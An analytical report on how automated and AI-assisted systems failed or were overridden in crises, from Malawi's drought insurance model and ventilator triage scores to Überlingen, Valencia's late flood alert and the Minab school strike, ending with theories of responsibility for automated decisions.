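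Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016 after the rains failed. In May, a national committee working with United Nations agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model used for the government's drought insurance put the number at 20,594, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid. The model also placed those people in central Malawi, although field studies showed that the south was worst affected. Based on the model's estimate, the government was due no payout under its policy.

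After the government disputed the result, investigators found that the satellite rainfall data agreed with gauges on the ground (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The error came from the type of maize assumed in the model, which takes 120 to 140 days to mature. The agency and researchers from a Malawian university surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to a type that takes 90 days. The faster type has less time than the slower one to recover after a dry spell, so later rain may not save it. Correcting the maize type raised the estimated number of people affected to about two million, and the policy paid 8.1 million dollars.

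The model had been consistent but wrong, and better rainfall data would not have helped. An interim analysis by the agency, cited by Reeves, suggests that the people who set up the model made the mistake because they concentrated on matching past droughts, which occurred when farmers grew the older maize. The government had agreed to the assumption, so the people who knew the country best had also missed the change.

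The corrected figure was still far below 6.5 million. The two numbers measure different things, because the model ignored rising food prices and the effects of the previous year's bad harvest. The designers' decision to leave out prices was partly a value judgement about whether insurance should count people who go hungry because maize has become too expensive.

The money arrived in January 2017, eight months after the food assessment, and covered about 2 per cent of the estimated cost of the response. Accounts differ on how the parties reached the sum. Malawi's finance minister had told a newspaper the previous September that they had agreed on four million dollars, which suggests bargaining. The agency told Reeves that nobody negotiated and that it had only corrected the crop assumption, but confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. VOA reported that the insurer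 rejected ActionAid's findings.

Malawi would have received nothing if nobody could reopen the trigger, but a trigger no longer prevents bargaining if people can reopen it whenever they dislike the result. A sensible compromise is to agree in advance on both the trigger and the appeal procedure, including what evidence counts and how quickly someone must decide.

The agency's later record suggests that this remains a problem. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examined its payouts from 2020 to 2023. Drought payments took a median of 116 days from the end of the season, against a target of 30 days from the trigger. The median was 68 days when countries where the model's estimates had not matched losses on the ground were excluded. Ministries and the agency also spent time revising and approving spending plans, then buying and distributing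 food.

Oxford Policy Management (2025), the consultancy that carried out the evaluation, studied five responses closely and found that only one reached people sooner than ordinary aid would have, by one month. In most of the others, families had already begun to sell assets or eat less before the aid arrived. The flood scheme in Bangladesh differed less in its trigger than in what followed, because the World Food Programme had a list of households and a way to pay them. Malawi eventually bought insurance again and received 11.2 million dollars in August 2024 after another drought (AllAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million*, 2024).

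### Scores for rationing ventilators

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American states and hospitals drew up plans for deciding who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Most relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which doctors had long used to describe how ill a patient is. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, based on measurements such as blood pressure and blood oxygen. A higher total predicts a higher risk of death. The plans gave priority to patients with low scores, who were more likely to survive, instead of following the usual practice of treating whoever came first.

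People chose the cut-offs that divide the score into groups, and these differ between plans. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three influential plans. A patient with a score of 7 would have been in the top group under New York's and Maryland's plans but in the second group under Pennsylvania's. A patient with a score of 13 would have been in the last group in Pennsylvania and New York but not in Maryland. Other plans also consider age, pregnancy, occupation or social disadvantage, according to *Simulating crisis triage*.

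Miller and colleagues tested the plans on records of about 112,000 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Under Pennsylvania's cut-offs, 2.7 per cent of Black patients in the top priority group died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients. The other two plans produced the same gap of 1.1 percentage points. The score overstated Black patients' risk of death, so some of them could have lost a ventilator to white patients who were no more likely to survive.

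SOFA's use of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, seems to be part of the reason. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. The Black patients were also nearly eight years younger on average, and SOFA ignores age. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis reduced the gap but did not remove it.

The bias varied with the severity of illness. In the third of Pennsylvania's four groups, slightly more Black than white patients died, though the difference could be due to chance. Black and white patients also had the same median score, and nearly equal shares of each fell into the top group. A larger study of 166,751 patients, summarised in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, nevertheless found that SOFA and two similar scores consistently overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

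Including age in triage scores would make their predictions of death more accurate. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 severely ill patients, found that each extra decade of age raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 extra points on the score. A score that included age also matched actual deaths better among Black, white and Hispanic patients, although some disparities remained. But it would give older patients lower priority because of their age. A hospital might have to make a value judgement about whether to save more lives or refuse to rank people by age.

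These studies tested plans, and none observed a hospital withholding a ventilator because of a score. The closest to real use is *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, which covers 498 intensive-care patients who were scored during a COVID-19 surge in case rationing became necessary. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. The scoring system was designed to save years of life as well as lives, which can lower the priority of groups with more chronic illness.

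*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* replays the city's first wave at one health system, assuming it could not expand its ventilator supply. Doctors following the guideline would have taken or withheld ventilators from about 164 people over 15 days. On average, ventilators would have gone from patients with a 44.4 per cent chance of survival to new arrivals with a 34.8 per cent chance. A rule written to save the most lives could therefore have caused more deaths, and only testing it on a realistic flow of patients could have revealed this.

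### Earthquake alerts from phones

Android phones contain motion sensors that can detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes how Google's software estimates an earthquake's location and magnitude within seconds when many phones in one area shake at once, then sends alerts ahead of the more destructive waves. A quiet notification warns of light shaking. For stronger shaking, the phone sounds a loud alarm, even on silent, and gives instructions to take cover.

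On 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Turkey at 4.17 in the morning. Google's researchers later reported in *Science* that the company's earthquake alert software had estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. It sent only 469 loud alarms and about half a million quiet notifications, which were unlikely to wake anyone.

The researchers then revised the algorithm and ran it on data from the same earthquake, and it produced about ten million loud alarms and 67 million quiet notifications. The phones had therefore recorded enough to justify a proper warning, and the failure lay in the calculation. The test is weaker evidence of how the algorithm will perform in the next earthquake, because the engineers knew the right answer when they revised it. An algorithm adjusted for large earthquakes may also raise more false alarms, and people who have run into the street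 for nothing may switch the alerts off. Google makes a judgement about this trade-off when it chooses how much shaking justifies the loud alarm.

Nobody had time to catch the error in the earthquake alert, as with the alarms that brake trains. Malawi's officials had months to challenge a bad number, and the officials in Valencia who sent a flood alert too late in 2024 had hours to act. People can exercise judgement on an earthquake alert only before and after the event, by testing the software on old earthquakes and studying its failures.

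### The decision not taken

Judging any of these systems requires knowing what would have happened without it, and researchers can rarely observe that in the field. Togo piloted geographic targeting in only one canton, and the error rates Aiken and colleagues report for it come from simulations. Nobody knows how many people the missing alarms in Turkey would have saved, since some of those warned would have had no safe place to reach.

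Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from learning that it was wrong. Miller and colleagues could tell that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death because hospitals had treated them and many survived. If a hospital denied a ventilator to a patient with a high score, the patient would probably die, and the prediction would appear correct.

Failures to act are especially easy to overlook. People noticed the mistake in Malawi because the government had counted the hungry independently. If the model had been the only source, its figure of 20,594 might have remained the official number. Even when money is paid out, there may be few records to study. Ward and colleagues found no monitoring documents for most of the payouts in their sample, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly progress reports.

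The places where researchers can test these systems are unusually favourable. Christian and colleagues worked in districts that had a history of floods and that a forecast already covered. Phone-based alerts work only where there are many phones, and phone-based aid only where people use them. Good results under those conditions are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in a crisis that cuts the power and phone networks on the first day.

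Organisations also choose which results to publish. Annan, who leads research at the International Rescue Committee, describes a six-month, four-country test of an AI assistant for displaced people. Staff scored its answers for safety and suitability, and the share that passed rose from 52 to 77 per cent. Because nearly a quarter still failed, the organisation had a person check every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the system. Annan wants aid groups to publish such failures so that others do not repeat them.

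## Individual cases: what went wrong and who answered

Inquiries, court cases and reporting on single events sometimes show what people knew at the time of a decision, which error rates like those from Togo do not. They also record who had to answer for the result.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko warned the Serpukhov-15 bunker that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed strike and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026) reports that he reasoned a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. He was right that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting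 off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov gave other reasons in later interviews. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing, though real missiles would not yet have been in range. He also admitted he had never been certain.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much his main argument lowered the chance that the alarm was genuine. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. There would then be about 100 false alarms for every genuine one. But relations were unusually tense that month, because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner. If the chance of an attack was really one in 1,000, an alarm was as likely to be genuine as false. Suppose also that only one attack in 100 would open with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance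 that this alarm was genuine then drops from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

If Petrov had been wrong, his mistake would also have been partly reversible. Radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later, but the Soviet leadership would have lost time it badly needed.

Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. He later said that rewarding him would have meant blaming the eminent scientists who had built the system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Petrov.

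### Two instructions over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner carried 69 people, most of them schoolchildren on their way to Spain, and the cargo plane carried two pilots. Both aircraft had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the equipment on nearby aircraft. When two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

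Peter Nielsen, a controller in Zurich, was handling that airspace alone from two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed flight into another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have alerted him to the converging aircraft. It had also shut down the main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but could not reach him by phone.

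Nielsen noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction, but Nielsen repeated his own and the crew continued to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the international rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS, but regulators had not yet settled which instruction pilots should follow. After Überlingen, the International Civil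 Aviation Organization made clear that pilots should follow TCAS.

Nielsen never faced a court. In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and both children in the crash, stabbed him to death. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. A German court had already held Germany liable for damages, because the country had never properly delegated control of that airspace to Skyguide.

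### Why one override worked

Petrov knew what an American attack would probably look like, which the satellite system did not take into account. Nielsen, by contrast, had less information than TCAS. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, while TCAS updated about once a second, and his screen did not show the instructions TCAS was giving the pilots. He therefore did not knowingly overrule it. The Russian crew did, with half a minute to decide whether to believe Nielsen or TCAS.

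The two machines also did different jobs. Oko gave an officer evidence to weigh against other evidence, whereas TCAS gave each crew half of a coordinated manoeuvre that works reliably only if both crews follow it. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the cargo crew would probably have stayed level and the airliner would have passed beneath them. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the system. They collided because the airliner's crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS.

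No general rule about whether people or machines should have the last word would have worked in both cases, because overruling the machine was right in the bunker but fatal in the air. An agency can do better by deciding separately for each system, based on how good the machine's information is compared with the person's, whether other people are relying on everyone to obey, and how much time there is to check. Regulators could have decided this for TCAS before 2002, since the near miss in Japan had shown them the problem.

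### Valencia's late alert

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Many of the worst-hit towns lie along the Poyo ravine, which is usually dry or nearly dry. A gauge upstream measured its flow in cubic metres per second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:35 | The state weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level |
| Around noon | The Poyo gauge shows 264 cubic metres per second |
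| 16:13 | The river basin authority reports that the flow has fallen to 28.7 |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee begins its meeting |
| 18:43 | The authority reports a flow of 1,686 |
| 18:55 | The gauge shows 2,282, shortly before the flood destroys it |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to every phone in the province |
| 20:28 | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, arrives at the emergency centre |

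The instruments worked for most of the day, and the alert system worked once somebody used it. As in Kerr County, people failed to act in time. Most of the victims were already dead when the alert sounded on phones, according to the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra.

In March 2025 the judge named two former officials as suspects in an investigation into negligent homicide: Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her second-in-command for emergencies. Both deny responsibility. Regional officials have pointed out that the basin authority sent no message about the rising ravine between 16:13 and 18:43. The judge says they did not lack information, because they also had the weather warnings and a large number of emergency calls. Mazón resigned as president in November 2025 but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only a higher court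 could investigate him. At the end of 2025 the case was still under investigation and nobody had stood trial.

An automatic trigger on the Poyo gauge would almost certainly have sent the phone alert earlier. The flow rose from 28.7 to 1,686 cubic metres per second between the two messages, so a trigger set anywhere in that range would have sent the alert by 18:43, at least 88 minutes before the actual one. People living downstream would have had time to climb to an upper floor.

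Choosing the threshold would have been harder beforehand than it looks now. A trigger set at 150 would have fired around noon, before the flow dropped by nine tenths, and some residents might have dismissed a second alert that evening as another false alarm. A trigger set at 500 would have fired only once, before the disaster, but it is easy to pick 500 after seeing the readings. A trigger linked to the red weather warning would have given more than twelve hours' notice, but it would also have alarmed the whole province every time the agency issued a red warning.

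A gauge on the Poyo could not have warned Utiel, an inland town that lies on a different river and flooded earlier in the day. The program would also have needed an instruction for what to do when the gauge stopped reporting, because software that treated a missing reading as no flow would have sent no warning when one was most needed. The alert that officials finally sent told people to avoid travelling. Many victims died on ground floors or in garages, where they had gone to save their cars, so a message telling them to move upstairs would have been more useful, and someone would have had to write it in advance for software to send it.

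### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Hospital in California had about 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for its first round of vaccinations. Many of its more than 1,300 resident doctors (qualified doctors still training in a speciality) treated COVID-19 patients every day, but only seven residents were on the list to receive a dose. The list also included some administrators and some doctors who saw their patients by video from home.

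The residents protested in the hospital. A manager told them that the algorithm, which ethicists and infectious disease specialists had spent weeks on, had clearly not worked properly. MIT Technology Review obtained the formula and found that it simply added up points. It used no trained model and followed the rules its designers had written.

Staff received more points the older they were, with a bonus for those over 65 or under 25. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they scored low on age and missed the bonus. The largest share of the points came from a person's job and department, based partly on how many of the staff there had caught COVID-19. The formula did not include whether someone treated infected patients, so it could not distinguish a doctor who had caught the virus on the ward from an employee who had caught it at home.

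Residents also rotate between departments, and ProPublica reported that they lost points because they had no fixed one. This is an easy mistake in any scoring system. If a program reads an empty department field as zero, a doctor who has worked on four dangerous wards gets the same department score as one who has worked on none.

Part of the result reflected a defensible value judgement. COVID-19 was far more likely to kill a 64-year-old than a 30-year-old, so a hospital that wanted mainly to prevent staff deaths might reasonably have vaccinated an older administrator before a young doctor. A hospital that wanted to protect the most exposed staff would have vaccinated the doctor first, and California's guidelines put residents in the highest tier. But nobody could defend the missing department as a judgement about priorities.

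Counting the people on the list by job was also a simple check that did not require understanding the formula. According to the residents' representatives, hospital leaders had learned of the problem days before the protest and decided not to change the list. If so, people made the decisive choice after the formula had run. Stanford apologised, accepted responsibility for the errors and promised to vaccinate the residents quickly. The residents were able to force this because they could see who was getting the vaccine, worked in the same building as the people in charge, and protested before the doses had run out. Few of the rural Togolese whom a phone model missed would have had any of those advantages.

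### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The death toll is still uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

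Several independent kinds of evidence support the main facts. The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States carried out the strike by mistake. People briefed on the investigation said officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

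The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. It came closest when Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

Explanations of why the mistake went uncorrected depend much more on anonymous officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool. It says the tool had no link to the official target database, so the correction never reached commanders. In another account, commanders did receive warnings. Cohen's sources say that, for the sake of "expediency", senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence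 on possible targets was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets.

Both accounts could be true. Commanders would have learned from the note that this building had become a school, while the alerts showed only that their information was old. If the note was decisive, much of the fault lies with whoever left the databases unconnected for years, but if the alerts were, commanders knew enough to order another look and chose not to.

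The age of the data cannot fully explain the strike. The Decoder cites a report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. A satellite picture from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on Bloomberg's reporting. If both dates are right, anyone who looked closely at the old images would have seen a school.

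### How much AI had to do with it

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Anthropic's language model Claude summarized documents for the system, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

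Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target list. The base was probably on a list that the military had built up over decades, long before Maven. The sources argue that AI would have been less likely to make this error, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but someone would have had to set the system that task. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but none of these accounts establishes that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target.

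In a later allegation, AI played a less direct role. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's reporting, officials involved in the unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is a stronger claim. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. If they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, this was the same kind of automation bias that Skitka found in students whose computer aid failed to prompt them. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the account of ignored alerts, unless Maven's users expected a specific warning about the school and received only the general one about old data.

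The same officials describe a loss of human checks. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. A commander could have restored those posts without changing Maven's software.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that engineers could have built such a check before the war, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because it may be that nobody had asked for one.

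Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Pentagon officials likewise say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, that human commanders decide on strikes, and that the system cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, The Yeshiva World reports.

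These replies are compatible, and together they place much of the responsibility on the commanders. Palantir points to data that the military supplied, and Anthropic and the Pentagon point to a human decision. But the Pentagon has not publicly said who made that decision or what information they had. If an officer had a few minutes to approve a package whose sources nobody had rechecked, his approval would satisfy Anthropic's policy but do little to protect the children.

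### An inquiry without a published result

A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, according to Cohen. Central Command then held on to them. Cohen's sources also say that leaders never ordered the usual third stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One American official disputed the implication, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

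President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. He later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for accountability. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike.

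Secrecy also has a practical drawback. Cohen's sources say that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake.

### The Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a CNN story of 18 September that cited four anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

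One of those sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". The second claim is an opinion about how China would have reacted. Keating, citing CNN's report, adds that military aircraft were already in the air. CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying, how the analyst had used the chatbot, or how the mistake was discovered.

Those gaps make it too early to call the incident a textbook example of automation bias, as Keating does. If the analyst ignored a cargo manifest or never opened it, that would support the label. If the analyst had only an ambiguous description, the main fault might have been reporting a guess as a finding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to brief colleagues on uncertainty. She thinks AI makes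 it easier to be confident and harder to see where information came from.

Human review could be said to have worked, because somebody found the error before anyone boarded the ship. But by then the false report had got past enough people for aircraft to be launched, and without knowing who found the error, nobody can tell whether a routine check or luck prevented the boarding. There is no public account of whether the analyst, a supervisor or the chatbot's supplier has had to answer for the report.

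### Selection and hindsight

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The Überlingen collision shows that deferring to a person is not always safer, and the Petrov incident shows the same about calmly obeying a machine. A case can also reveal a mechanism that averages hide, such as a blank department field that lowers a doctor's score, but it cannot show how often that mechanism operates.

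Petrov is famous because the alarm was false and the stakes were enormous. Crews who obey TCAS and land safely do not become famous, and neither do officials who override a good forecast on a night when nothing much happens. The best-known stories therefore give a distorted picture of human overrides. Petrov's case is an example in favour of doubting machines, but the case of the American warship *Vincennes* is an equally good example in favour of trusting them. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Members of the crew had reported the airliner descending towards them, while the ship's own computer records showed it climbing.

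Public interest also affects which cases become known. Journalists had a strong reason to investigate AI's part in Minab, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarrelled in public over military uses of Claude. If the same strike had been planned on paper maps, they might have written less about software and more about databases. The incident with the Chinese ship became known only because four people talked. Supervisors may have quietly thrown out other false reports, and there may be some that nobody has yet recognised as false.

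Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned of a particular outcome rated it more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it. The analyst's note about Minab was one entry among a great many in 2019, though it now seems impossible to miss. Similarly, anyone reading the Valencia timeline today knows which of the day's readings mattered.

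One way to correct for this is to examine all the similar cases in which nothing went wrong. For Minab, an investigator would ask how many targets on the first day carried a warning about old intelligence, and how many of those turned out to be civilian buildings. If only a few carried one, approving the school would look like a serious individual lapse. If hundreds did, the warning would be weaker evidence about this particular site, and the decision to press ahead with the whole list would deserve more of the blame.

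A decision can also look better in hindsight than it was. Petrov would have reasoned well on the same evidence even if the attack had been real. No one knows whether reporting an attack would have led to war, since his superiors could have doubted the report too.

A series of cases is better evidence than the most dramatic one, if somebody keeps the records. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but this alone does not show that AI was the cause, because the pace or purpose of the strikes may have changed at the same time. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Unless a military checks ordinary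 strikes as well as notorious ones, it cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

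## Who answers for an automated decision: theories of responsibility and the law

Most of the people who shape an automated decision make their choices long before the night of the flood. Take a county that buys a trained flood model and connects it to its sirens:

| Who | What they can know | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Council that sets the goal | What residents value and what the county can afford | Whether the system should protect lives, years of life or property |
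| Engineers who build the model | The training data, the test results and the kinds of flood missing from both | The design, the tests and the warnings in the manual |
| Official who chooses the threshold | Roughly what a missed flood and a false alarm would cost | How readily the sirens sound |
| Manager who buys the system | What the supplier discloses | The contract, including access to records, and whether to buy at all |
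| Duty officer who operates it | The state of the roads and what callers report that night | Whether to override it, if there is time |
| Reviewer who checks it afterwards | What happened, if somebody kept records | Whether anyone corrects the system before the next flood |

The duty officer knows most about what happened that night but can change little about the system, while the engineers who understand the model may never have seen the valley. Medsker and Virmani (2026) call this "distributed causation" in *The accountability vacuum*. The problem is older than AI: after the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court also had to trace responsibility from one controller back to the managers who had let him work alone.

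### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can influence it. Matthias argued that nobody meets this condition for machines that keep learning in use, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machines will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

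Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon that chooses its own targets commits what would be a war crime, the programmers can reply that they warned the army it might attack the wrong people, and the commander that he did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for its deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

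Both arguments depend on unpredictability, and many crisis systems are fairly predictable. Engineers can work out in advance what the Rotterdam barrier will do at any forecast water level. They cannot predict every output of a trained flood model, but if the model stays fixed after training, they can measure how often and in what conditions it is wrong. Someone could also have found the mistake about Malawi's maize in advance by asking farmers.

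Critics of the gap reply that using an unpredictable system is itself a choice. A man who lets a dog of uncertain temper loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which child it would bite. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap opens depends on what societies demand of engineers and companies as well as on the technology. Medsker and Virmani note that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers following Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral laws. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, they argue, so blaming a failure on a system's autonomy draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, trained it and put it to use. Their remark that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's" is hard to reconcile with this argument, because if people made all those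 choices, an investigator can ask each of them to explain their part.

The reply is right about most failures, but sometimes there is no culprit to find. Suppose officials miss ten of every 100 dangerous floods and a well-tested model misses five. The council publishes both figures and adopts the model, which then misses a flood that kills three people. Nobody deserves punishment, because the council knew this would happen sooner or later, the engineers did careful work and the duty officer saw nothing wrong. Much the same is true of a vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one, and several countries compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. The dead residents' families could similarly have a claim to money and an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

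### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that people who dispute "the" responsibility gap are often discussing different problems. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain to others, or even to themselves, why the system acted as it did.
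- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from the authorities, for example because the supplier treats the model as a trade secret.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use the system do not know what they ought to do to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A court could convict an engineer without the residents learning why the sirens were silent. Even if a county published all the code and every reading from that night, investigators might still find nobody at fault.

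Active responsibility deserves more attention in crisis management than it gets, because it concerns what people do before anyone is hurt. In Malawi, the main failure was apparently that nobody was assigned to check whether farmers still grew the maize in the model. Assigning someone would have required little effort and helped hungry families more than identifying a culprit eight months later.

### The moral crumple zone

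When a complex automated system fails, people sometimes blame the nearest operator, even though that person had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

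One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the equipment had signalled it to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the accident.

A later case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver fits Elish's description, but accident investigators also found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone.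 They criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, because it had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

One way to judge an operator is to ask what other competent people would have done in the same position. In Skitka's flight simulator study, all but one of the students with a computer aid followed at least one of its false instructions. When nearly everyone makes an error, an inquiry that blames the individual has probably missed the cause.

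### Twenty seconds for each recommendation

Many organisations answer these worries by keeping a person in the loop. Mahanta and Johnson claim in *Beyond the algorithm* that as long as people make the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement, not the algorithm.

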